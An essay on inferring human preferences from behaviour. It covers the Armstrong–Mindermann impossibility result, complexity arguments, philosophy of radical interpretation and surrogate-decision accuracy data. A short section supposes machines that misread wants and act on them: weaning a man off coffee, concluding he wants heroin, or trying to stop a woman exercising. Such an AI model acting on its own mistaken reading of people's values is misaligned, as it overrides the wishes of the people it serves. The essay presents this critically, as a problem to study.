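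All of this is easy to program. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and remembers the best one so far. A programming language L is c-reasonable if none of the four composite operations ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair:

$$\max_{(p,R),\,F_i}\big[K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R)\big]\;\le\; c$$

K_L is the Kolmogorov complexity in that language. A language is reasonable if it is c-reasonable for a c that seems intuitively low enough.

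According to Proposition 7, in a c-reasonable language all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy. The proof starts from that simplest pair. F₁ turns it into the indifferent pair and adds at most c bits, and F₂ and F₃ turn it into the other two, each also adding at most c bits.

Proposition 8 concerns the sign of the reward. If a pair is compatible with the policy, its reversal has the same complexity to within c bits, because F₄ turns each into the other. The sensible reading can be reversed too, so an observer who had eliminated all the degenerate pairs would still need another reason to believe that the woman wants to be healthy rather than unhealthy.

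Invented figures can illustrate these results for a real person, whose policy covers far more than two decisions. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits, c is 300, and the reading people would accept takes 1,100,000 bits. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,300 bits each. An observer who halves a pair's weight for every extra bit would give each of them at least 2^99,700 times the weight of the acceptable reading, and more data about the person would not reduce this factor. However, the 1,100,000 figure is an assumption that neither proposition supports.

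### The step that remains a conjecture

The two propositions show that the degenerate pairs lie within a few bits of the minimum complexity, but they don't establish how complex the sensible pair is. It might also lie that close to the minimum, or even be the simplest pair of all. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that a reasonable pair, meaning one compatible with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They offer mostly qualitative arguments, because a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably already solve the problem. A machine could search for the pair that met it.

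The early version presented this step as a theorem. It measured how far each action falls short of the best one available by the person's own reward function. On the sensible reading, the woman falls short by 0 in the morning and by 0.4 in the evening. The shortfall is always 0 on the indifferent and greedy readings, and always 1 on the reversed greedy reading. If a full list of these shortfalls is complex even for someone who already knows the policy, the sensible reading must be longer than the degenerate ones. A NIPS reviewer objected that this condition was a strong, unjustified assumption, and that the constant in it might be large enough to make the result unimpressive. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation, and the published version calls the step a conjecture.

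Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is based on the amount of detail in human bias. In experiments on anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects people's judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to reproduce all such quantities. This shows that the planner is complex, but to support the conjecture, the detail would have to be missing from the policy. Most of it is in the policy, which includes what each person would pay after seeing each number.

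The argument from contingency starts from the observation that people who know the same facts judge rationality differently, depending on their culture, their personality and even the order of the questions. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A judgment of someone's rationality therefore contains information about the person making it as well as the person being judged.

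But the woman's policy includes how she would answer if someone asked whether the cake was a mistake. The sensible reading might therefore add only a short instruction to accept her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's assessments of their own rationality change with their history and with how someone presents the issue, so the instruction would also have to specify which of her possible answers counts. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the specification has to be long.

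Finally, they point out that people have studied human rationality for several thousand years without finding a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour. They call this indicative, but not a proof. Together, the arguments make the conjecture plausible.

If it is true, an observer who prefers simplicity will choose wrongly. If it is false, simplicity may fail to decide between the sensible reading and the degenerate ones, or may favour the sensible reading by at most c bits. Even a ten-bit advantage could matter, since it amounts to odds of about a thousand to one. Similarly, if a minus sign adds ten bits, the version without it is about a thousand times as likely. But which version needs the minus sign could depend on whether the language is built around penalties to minimise or rewards to maximise, so an observer could hardly treat the difference as evidence about whether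 the woman likes exercise.

### Where simplicity does help

Theorem 1 is one of the No Free Lunch theorems. The best-known ones concern prediction, and a learner can avoid the limits they describe by favouring simple hypotheses. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that if every way of labelling the examples in a two-category problem is equally likely, every learning method is right about half the time on average on examples it hasn't seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the expected error of every method as (k − 1)/k when there are k possible labels, which is 90 per cent for ten labels.

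These theorems assume that the data are random, which real data rarely are. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real data sets are highly compressible. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. In one experiment, networks designed to recognise images managed to learn from tables of data on airline delays and clicks, which the researchers had rearranged to look like images. Goldblum and colleagues also use a bound on the error that a model makes on new data, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

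$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where K is the model's complexity in bits and n the number of training examples. A model of 1,000 bits that has learned from 100,000 examples will, with 95 per cent probability, have an error rate on new data at most 6 percentage points higher than on its training data.

Philosophers of statistics dispute how much this justifies Occam's razor. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that a method Goldblum and colleagues cite, which predicts by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, fails to deliver a universal method of prediction. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a sequence in which the next symbol is always one that the predictor considers no more likely than the alternative. Another program could produce this sequence, but the predictor never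 learns it. According to Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the classical theorems connect good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and recent explanations of deep learning wrongly cite them to support claims about the simplicity of individual models. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) proposes that a learning method needs an assumption about the problem as well as data, and should be justified relative to that assumption. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) takes the same view of simplicity, denying that it has an absolute justification.

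So prediction needs assumptions too, but new observations can show that those assumptions are wrong. Suppose an observer has seen the woman exercise on ten mornings and predicts that she will exercise on the eleventh. If she stays in bed, the observer learns that the pattern was too simple. But an observer who wrongly concludes that she hates exercise and always does what she hates will also predict that she exercises, and will be right every morning that she does. All five readings make the same predictions, so they have the same error on new data, and a bound on that error can't show which of them is true.

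### Objections to the simplicity result

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal claim is false in some of the languages that could be used to measure complexity. A designer could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 means the sensible interpretation of a person and every other interpretation takes millions of symbols. Kolmogorov complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

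The objection is weaker than it looks, because in any language the degenerate pairs are more complex than the sensible one by at most the number of bits needed to encode the composite operations. A language that favours the sensible reading by a million bits must therefore need a million bits for a task such as adding a minus sign or ignoring an input. Ordinary programming languages need far fewer. People don't seem to think in such a language either, since anyone can understand the claim that the woman wants nothing and exercises out of habit, even while rejecting it. A designer could still build such a language, but only by deciding in advance which readings to favour.

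One of Armstrong's readers objected that a short description of behaviour would keep goals separate from everything else. In the reader's example, hockey teams change ends for the second period. A description that lists each team's goal separately needs only one change, whereas a description of the players' movements has to be rewritten from scratch. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from everything else, but he agreed that this was worth investigating empirically.

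The hockey example doesn't affect Proposition 7. Even if the shortest program for a team's behaviour has a separate part for the goal, the indifferent pair can include that whole program in its planner and be just as short. The example also doesn't determine whether the team wants to win or lose, because a team that wants to lose and always does the opposite of what it wants also changes ends at half-time. It does count against Conjecture 9, because it gives a reason to expect a description close to the shortest to contain something like goals and plans. An observer who could look inside that description might find them, which is one reason Armstrong is interested in white-box access.

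**Other measures of simplicity.** Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix. The indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair would run the policy once for every available action, but a planner that may read the reward function's code can recognise the greedy one and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair, and limiting that of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent one.

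Some of their correspondents suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the three standard pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, the woman might be indifferent in the morning, exercising for no reason, and greedy in the evening, wanting the cake. In a note on Armstrong's informal version, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive but not conclusive for the complexity penalties that machine-learning engineers actually use.

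Since people share many biases, an observer could require the same planner for everyone. The published proofs concern one person, so what follows is an inference from their constructions. Suppose the woman has a neighbour who stays in bed and eats cake. The planner that always returns exercise and cake doesn't match his behaviour, so the indifferent pair fails. The greedy planner still works, because each person can have a reward function that gives 1 to whatever they do, which is the highest reward available. The reversed greedy planner works for the same reason.

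With thousands of people, the greedy reading may become more complex than a sensible one. On a sensible reading, the observer describes human biases once, in the shared planner, but on the greedy reading the observer has to repeat them in every person's reward function. This makes the sensible reading simpler if each reward function must be described separately. If the descriptions can share code, the observer needs to describe the biases only once on the greedy reading too, and the advantage disappears. In neither case does simplicity rule out the reversed sensible reading, since one reversed planner serves everybody. Studying more people can therefore exclude some absurd readings, but it can't show whether people want what they seem to want or the opposite.

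**The lack of experiments.** Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper had no human participants and little evidence for its strong claims, and added that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't guarantee the true reward function. The point about existing methods is fair if the goal is to reproduce what an expert does, because all five readings reproduce it equally well. But it doesn't address the paper's argument, which is about a machine that has to do better than the person it learned from.

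### Same predictions, different advice

In physics, the choice between theories that make identical predictions doesn't matter in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. Most people reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, but an engineer who accepted them would still calculate the same path for a satellite.

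Inferring preferences can go badly wrong, because a machine uses the reward function to choose actions as well as to predict them. A commenter under the post gives two examples. A man drinks coffee every morning, but perhaps he would rather not and only drinks it because he can't wake up without it. In that case, a helpful machine would wean him off it. He also doesn't take heroin. If he tried it, he would be happy and would behave like someone who wants more, so a machine might infer that he wants heroin and that his abstinence is a mistake. Both inferences imply that something he does now is a mistake the machine should correct, and both can be consistent with all his behaviour. Most people would accept that the first could be true but find the second appalling.

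Averaging over the readings doesn't solve the problem. If a machine gives equal weight to the five in the table, the average reward for exercise is (0 + 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.6)/5 = 0, and the average for cake is also 0, so it has no reason to prefer any day to any other. To give the woman useful advice, it has to weight the readings unequally, and her behaviour can't determine the weights. A machine that starts out thinking the sensible reading is a hundred times as likely as its reversal will still think so after watching her for forty years. One that starts with the opposite odds will keep those, and will try to stop her exercising even though both machines have learned everything about what she does.

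## How people read one another, and what makes a reading correct

People choose among the readings of the woman's day without effort. If she says in the morning that she shouldn't have eaten the cake, they conclude that eating it was a mistake. But she says the same words on the reversed reading, where she wants the cake. Her listeners must therefore also be assuming that regret usually signals a mistake.

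### Normative assumptions

Armstrong defines a normative assumption exactly in *Normative assumptions*, a forum post about regret. It is an assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that lead to the same policy, so that p(R) = p′(R′). Observation alone can't change the odds between such pairs. A normative assumption changes them either by setting different odds at the start or by adding an extra update after certain observations. The two forms are equivalent, but one may be much easier to compute than the other.

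Suppose an observer considers the sensible reading and its reversal equally likely, and assumes that expressed regret favours, by nine to one, a reading on which the act was a mistake. When the woman expresses regret about the cake, ordinary updating leaves the odds even, but the assumption about regret moves them to nine to one in favour of the sensible reading. Nothing she does could show the observer that the nine-to-one figure was wrong.

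Other normative assumptions are just as familiar. Drink impairs judgement, so what a man plans when sober is better evidence of what he wants than what he orders when drunk. Calm statements are also better evidence than angry ones.

Armstrong applies the regret assumption to an invented example. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword but "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone. Let a be how much more this person wants the sword than the iPhone. Let x be how much more they want to say they are happy than unhappy after getting the sword, and y the same after getting the iPhone. If the person is fully rational, their words imply that x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. If they are fully anti-rational and always do what they least want, their words imply that x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0. In either case, a can have any value, because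 the person doesn't choose the gift.

If we assume the regret is sincere, we add the constraint a ≥ 0, so the person wants the sword. Surprisingly, this doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner. On that reading, the person wants the sword and also wants to lie about it, but fails badly at lying.

Now suppose the person can influence which gift arrives and tries to get the sword. The fully anti-rational planner no longer fits, because an anti-rational person who wanted the sword would have tried for the iPhone. A planner that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech still fits, but it is more complex than one that is rational about both. We could not choose between the readings by simplicity alone, but simplicity can help once a normative assumption has settled part of the answer.

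Regret gives an observer only limited help in telling biases from values, because it is not always sincere. People thank relatives they are formal with for presents they dislike, and one reader of the post imagined a person who regrets every choice. A rule for when to trust regret would have to be complicated, and an observer who allows complicated rules again has trouble telling biases from values.

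In a companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong asks why almost everyone calls anchoring a bias. He compares three situations in which something other than the product changes what a buyer will pay. In the first, the buyer hears a random number in a quiet classroom. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and in the third, the seller does so while the whole world watches. Armstrong would call the change a bias in the classroom, perfectly rational in front of the world, and somewhere in between when the insult or compliment is private. The pattern of behaviour is the same each time, but people regard public humiliation as highly relevant to what someone values and random numbers as irrelevant.

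He concludes that a theory of rationality is mainly about what shouldn't matter to a choice. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because people accept the time of day as a reason. A commenter adds that someone who enjoyed anchoring on numbers could sensibly pay for that pleasure, as they would for any other. To call anchoring a bias, an observer needs an account of what sort of things people care about, and the commenter agrees with Armstrong that this account can't be derived from a policy.

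### How people agree without refuting the theorem

Many people reject the impossibility result at first, and Armstrong himself found it counter-intuitive. People seem to do what the theorem rules out when they watch a friend, work out what she wants, hear her confirm it, and use the answer to predict what she does next.

Armstrong's explanation begins with two faculties. One, E, attributes wants to people, and the other, P, uses those wants to predict behaviour. He supposes that evolution, being lazy, gave everyone much the same E. Suppose Henry and Jane both watch Kate, and let h_K be the record of what she does in ordinary circumstances. They will attribute similar wants to her. Kate can also apply her own E to herself, using a fuller record ȟ_K that includes her private deliberations, and she too reaches a similar answer:

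$$E_H(h_K)\;\approx\;E_J(h_K)\;\approx\;E_K(\check h_K)$$

This would explain why Henry agrees with Jane and why Kate tells them both they are right, but not why they predict her so well. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that people's goals, their understanding of their own rationality and their expectations of one another's behaviour evolved together. It was apparently easier for evolution to base predictions on attributed goals than to keep attribution and prediction separate.

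For an observer without E, the same method would be needlessly complicated. Armstrong compares it to explaining lightning by Thor's anger. People find that explanation simple because they can easily imagine an angry person, but describing an angry mind from scratch is far more complex than describing electromagnetism.

None of this conflicts with the theorem, which concerns what follows from behaviour alone. Henry and Jane start with both behaviour and E, which contains the normative assumptions. Armstrong offers no experiment to support the evolutionary explanation, so it remains a conjecture. But the reconciliation would work equally well if people acquired part of E from their upbringing, because it only requires that they share E.

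Armstrong expects both faculties to fail for strange minds or for people who have altered themselves, and he grants that E varies somewhat between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong recommends trusting intuition when people judge one another, but he thinks the theorem matters more for a machine that could transform the world.

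### What older theories of interpretation exclude

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked how anyone could interpret a completely unknown language. Their best-known answers each add a constraint that we can apply to the five readings of the woman's day.

W. V. O. Quine imagines a translator who hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the translator's only evidence is the speaker's readiness to assent to or dissent from sentences in observable circumstances. The translation "rabbit" fits this evidence, but so does "undetached rabbit-part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which translation is right.

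Quine's evidence rules out none of the five readings of the woman, because they all fit everything she does and says. If his reasoning carried over to wants, there would be no fact about whether she would rather be healthy or ill. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't imply this, because it assumes that she has a reward function.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, noticed that an interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to know what the speaker means, and has to know what the speaker means to know what the speaker believes. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter must therefore work out both together, and draws an analogy with decision theory. The planner and the reward function pose the same difficulty, because both are unknown and must be inferred from the same evidence. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*,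 his solution is to hold one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter does this by following the principle of charity, which means presuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right.

Presuming that the woman's beliefs are true doesn't settle what she wants, because she can have true beliefs about exercise and cake on all five readings. But Davidson, in a formula that David Lewis quotes, also asks the interpreter to find the speaker "a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. That requirement counts against the reversed sensible reading, on which she wants to be unhealthy.

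Davidson held that interpretation requires charity, a point that Avramides (2025) takes up in *Charity Goes Deep*. If he is right, someone who claims that the woman hates everything she does has not interpreted her at all. But a machine could still act on that claim, because it needs only a set of numbers to maximise.

A reversed person can't be exposed the way a liar can. Stokhof argues in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* that a perennial liar can't escape discovery without completely separating words from deeds, because people don't fully control what they do. But on the reversed reading, the woman's words and deeds agree with each other, and both run against her wants, so there is no mismatch for anyone to notice.

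**Lewis.** Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to derive what Karl believes, desires and means. He isn't interested in how anyone could carry this out. His question is how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, and he proposes six principles. Four of them mainly concern Karl's language, and two bear directly on his wants:

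- Rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, his action should be the best available to him, or one of the best.
- Charity requires that Karl believe and desire roughly what the interpreter would in his place. He may have learned to like raw eel, but his desires and the interpreter's should come from approximately the same basic values.

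Here is how the five readings fare:

| Reading | Does she do what is best by its rewards? | Would an interpreter share these wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | yes, since every option is worth the same | no, she wants nothing |
| Greedy | yes | not over a whole life, in which she wants every slip and stumble |
| Reversed greedy | never | no, she hates everything she does |
| Sensible | only in the morning | yes |
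| Reversed sensible | only in the evening | no, she wants to be unhealthy |

Strict Rationalization rules out both reversed readings. But it also rules out the sensible one, and it keeps the two that make her faultless for the wrong reasons. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a case in which anything Karl did would trivially confirm both principles. The greedy reading satisfies Rationalization just as trivially, because it can be built from any behaviour.

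Lewis did not demand strict rationality. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, pieces together his mature view from papers and letters. On this view, common sense treats people as roughly rational, which leaves room for error. This doesn't separate the sensible reading of the woman's two decisions from its reversal, because she gets one decision right on each reading. Over a lifetime of decisions it would, if people mostly choose well. If every decision has two options of unequal value, and she chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time on one reading, she does so only 10 per cent of the time on its reversal.

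On the greedy reading, she chooses correctly every time, so ruling it out requires a limit on what people can want. Lewis's "principles of humanity" set one by presuming that people have intelligible desires. He thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, and he also ruled out arbitrarily gerrymandered desires. A reward function that gives 1 to each thing a person happens to do, including missing the bus and spilling the coffee, looks like a clear example of a gerrymandered desire. He expected that without these principles, far too many interpretations would fit the causes and effects of Karl's inner states.

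Whether the sensible reading then wins depends on how the principles combine. If a reading only has to make the person rational enough, the greedy and sensible readings both pass, and the sensible one wins because the wants it attributes are more intelligible. If every additional rational act counts in a reading's favour, the greedy reading keeps an advantage. Elliott's account fits the first option better, since he treats the idea that Lewis wanted to maximise rationality as a source of common myths. But Lewis only sketched these principles, so an engineer would still have to decide how much irrationality to accept in exchange for more intelligible wants.

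In the definition Armstrong quotes, an observer who takes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This predicts the outcome well when AlphaZero plays Go. For the woman, assuming she is rational excludes the reversed readings, and asking what she ought to want excludes the indifferent and greedy ones. But the observer also predicts that she will skip the cake. When she eats it, the observer has to revise their view of her wants, her beliefs or her rationality, and predicting her behavior correctly can't show which revision is right.

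Armstrong therefore distinguishes a preference stance, which an observer takes to learn what people want, not just what they will do. He imagines a superintelligent machine that predicts people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that the machine would not be wrong.

### What makes a reading correct

Most people would say the machine is wrong, because it treats every mistake as something the person wanted. Whether that judgment is justified depends on what makes a claim about someone's wants correct.

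On the realist answer, a reading is correct when it matches a fact about what the person prefers. Veedrac, a commenter whose remarks prompted Armstrong's post on the preference stance, takes this view. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. On this view, the theorem concerns only how preferences are represented. Temperatures can likewise be represented by numbers that rise with heat or by numbers that fall with it, and the same object is hotter either way.

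The analogy shows that there can be an underlying fact even when we choose the scale, but it doesn't show how to read the scale. A machine that is told to maximise temperature and has the scale upside down will freeze the room, though someone could discover the error by touching a radiator. We can't check the sign of the woman's rewards in a similar way from her behaviour. Veedrac proposes looking to her mental states instead, arguing that an observer who fully understood them would know that she likes some things better than others. Theorem 1 can't rule this out, because it concerns only behaviour. But Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in her mental states.

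If the realist is right, the third premise describes how people gather evidence, and the assumptions they share may be false. Agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. If a hundred observers were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent errors, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if they all use the same faculty and make the same mistakes, the other 99 add no evidence to the first. A record of good predictions doesn't help much either, because the reversed reading would have led to the same predictions. Even the woman's own agreement comes partly from applying that faculty to herself.

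People read one another using a shared method, and that method partly defines which reading is correct. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong contrasts two questions: whether a teapot is orbiting somewhere between Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. The teapot question has an answer even if nobody ever looks. Everyone already knows the relevant facts about the match, so whether Argentina properly won depends on whether winning means the official result or a result within the rules.

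Armstrong thinks human values are more like the match. Researchers often say that people have a true reward function R and that a procedure P finds it, but all the researchers have is P. Speaking this way can lead them to respond to a bad answer from P by trying to make it converge better on R, when they should be asking whether P is a good definition of human values. He thinks the warning holds even if R exists, because nobody has defined it well enough to aim at.

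Lewis takes a related view in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he writes that the scheme of interpretation that best meets the constraints for a whole kind of creature is automatically correct. He compares people to pocket calculators of one model, in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 contains a particular number. A defective calculator in that state still has the number in its register, even if the state no longer does its usual job. Likewise, someone with ordinary human states could want health even if the best interpretation of that person alone didn't include the desire. When schemes tie for best but disagree, Lewis accepts that the person's wants are indeterminate.

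On this second view, people's shared assumptions help make a reading correct, so correctness depends partly on agreement. Current agreement isn't enough, though, because people sometimes decide, by standards they already shared, that everyone misread somebody. Jessica Taylor made a similar point in the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where she refused to let a machine act on her current picture of someone's values when that picture could rest on bad information. A definition therefore has to specify whose judgements count and after how much reflection, and Armstrong admits that different cultures would answer these questions very differently.

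In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that a person's present preferences don't determine what they would want in most future situations, because a brain can't hold enough information to rank every state of the world and a little new information can reverse a considered view. Vinding gave up classical utilitarianism for negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. He compares asking what people today want from alien states of consciousness to asking what our ancestors of ten million years ago wanted from space colonisation. He calls expecting an answer a "Platonization of human preferences". Alexey Turchin also denies that people have real values for a machine to learn, and concludes that designers need some other way to draw up a list of preferences.

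The argument from storage is not convincing by itself. Someone who has learned to multiply can multiply numbers they have never seen, and a short rule such as "less suffering is better" can rank a vast number of worlds that nobody has pictured. Vinding's point about sensitivity is stronger. If the order in which someone hears two arguments decides which view they adopt, their present preferences don't favour either view. He accepts that people can still build rough rules into machines, so his conclusion is a much bigger problem for ambitious value learning than for an assistant that manages an alarm clock.

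If he is right, the third premise can be true of everyday wants and still leave a machine without an answer about unfamiliar ones. Observers might agree about those too, but their agreement would show only that they supply the missing answer in the same way.

A commenter on Armstrong's work offers an analogy suggesting that the theorem doesn't prove there are no values to learn. With a few words replaced, the commenter says, the same argument would prove that computers have no files. A simulation of every particle in a computer could predict everything on its screen without mentioning files. Finding the files requires a rough but useful assumption that connects the word to the physics, such as that files are what appears when someone clicks on the file viewer. A similarly rough but useful assumption for values would be that people's actions serve their values better than most of the alternatives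 would.

Theorem 1 has a counterpart for computer files, since for any disk and any document, some possible viewer displays the document, if only by ignoring the disk. Nobody concludes from this that files don't exist. But a computer comes with a viewer chosen by its manufacturer, and people have no manufacturer. Their nearest equivalent to that viewer is the faculty they use to read one another. The analogy is therefore a reply to the claim that missing assumptions prove values unreal, but it doesn't settle whether that faculty discovers values or helps to define them.

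Armstrong has found that this disagreement often makes no practical difference. He says that a conclusion B doesn't follow without an assumption A, his opponents reply that A is obviously true, and he accepts A anyway. In the woman's case, A might be that regret usually signals a mistake, and B that she would be better off without the cake. Someone who thinks A is obviously true and someone who merely chooses to accept it would build the same assistant. Their approaches would differ only if people began to disagree about A, or if A led to a bizarre answer in a new situation. The realist would then look for better evidence of what the woman wants, while Armstrong would ask whether A still belongs in the definition. Vinding would expect that at some point someone simply has to choose.

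## How well people agree about what others want

The fourth premise is that people's judgments of one another agree, and are right, often enough to be useful. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the agreement "much better than random" but gives no figure. In *Is my result wrong?*, the post that introduces the faculties E and P, he appeals to agreement between observers, confirmation by the person they observe, and successful predictions of that person's behavior.

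An observer can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others. For example, a stranger who has noticed that the woman eats cake every evening can predict that she will eat cake tomorrow, but may have no idea what she wants.

### Simple goals

Children can recognize simple goals in others before they can talk much. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In one experiment, an adult was writing with a marker, which fell off the table without the adult noticing. When the adult began searching, children of 12 to 18 months pointed to the marker or fetched it. A child who does this assumes that the adult wants to find the marker rather than to keep searching in vain.

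Children take a few more years to separate wants from beliefs and outcomes. In the Sally-and-Anne test, Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. Typically developing children can do this at about four. At the same age, they can distinguish their own aims from what happens. In another experiment, children named one of six targets and shot at it with a toy gun, while the experimenter secretly controlled which target they hit. Typical four-year-olds still named the target they had meant to hit.

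People also see goals where there are none. In a 2002 study, participants watched animations of two moving triangles, some designed to suggest thoughts and feelings. Because triangles have no goals, an interpretation can be accurate only by matching what the animation was meant to convey. The task therefore measures agreement between people rather than knowledge of anyone's mind. Autistic participants gave fewer and less accurate interpretations, which is one exception to Armstrong's supposition that everyone has much the same E.

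Langley and colleagues also cite a study of identical and non-identical twins at age five that attributed differences in theory of mind more to environment than to genes. This suggests that upbringing affects how well people use the faculty. Preschool children with siblings at home, for example, did better than only children. The twin result is still compatible with Armstrong's evolutionary explanation, because twin studies only explain how people differ, and a faculty that evolution gave to everyone would not show up as a difference.

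### Disagreement about reasons and mistakes

The disagreements that Armstrong and Mindermann cite to support their conjecture about complexity also count against the fourth premise. In Joan Miller's 1984 comparison, Americans typically explained an act by the character of the person who did it, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. If the woman ate the cake because she is self-indulgent, her eating it is evidence of what she likes, but if she ate it because her sister had baked it, she may not like cake at all. Armstrong and Mindermann quote Miller's conclusion that the difference came from contrasting cultural conceptions of the person, not from differences in information, so the two groups might still disagree if they had more facts about the woman.

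However, Miller compared explanations, and people who explain an act differently may still agree about what the person wanted. An American and an Indian observer could disagree about why the woman took the cake but agree that she enjoyed it.

The dispute over the Allais paradox concerns what counts as a mistake. In the standard version, people first choose between a guaranteed million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the guaranteed million. When then offered an 11 per cent chance of a million or a 10 per cent chance of five million, many of the same people choose the chance of five million. Let u be the value of a million, v the value of five million, and 0 the value of nothing. The first choice implies that 0.11u is greater than 0.10v, and the second implies the opposite.

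An observer who thinks this irrational will want to correct one of the choices. Another may think that certainty is worth paying for, and will correct neither. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the paradox in 1974, and a machine that learned from their participants what counts as a mistake would get conflicting instructions. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument, so the instructions would also depend on whether the machine asked them before or after they heard it.

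People's judgements of themselves vary too. Besides the effect of question order, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2015 study of the bias blind spot, people's tendency to miss in themselves a bias they notice in others. Both make a person's own account less reliable for checking an observer's judgement. If the woman denies that the cake was a mistake, her friends may have misread her, or they may have noticed something she can't see.

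None of this gives a rate of agreement. For that, the best evidence comes from hospitals.

### Relatives and patients

When patients can't speak for themselves, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. For example, they ask whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if the patient is in a coma after a stroke, with little hope of waking. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers.

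A systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Those the patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law assigned.

How much better than random this is depends on what patients usually say. If their answers split evenly between yes and no, a coin would be right half the time. But if 90 per cent say yes, a surrogate who always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

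$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each side says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

A 2013 study of stroke decisions with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how much the correction can matter. Its 200 pairs agreed 76.5 per cent of the time overall, which looks better than the review's average. The table shows the agreement rate for each of the four choices and the chance rate calculated from the study's counts.

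| Choice | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 95% | 0.18 |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 86% | 0.07 |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 71% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 50% | −0.02 |

In the first row, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and almost all the surrogates predicted that they would. The other five would have refused it, and the surrogates identified just one of them. A surrogate's personal knowledge would have mattered most for these five patients.

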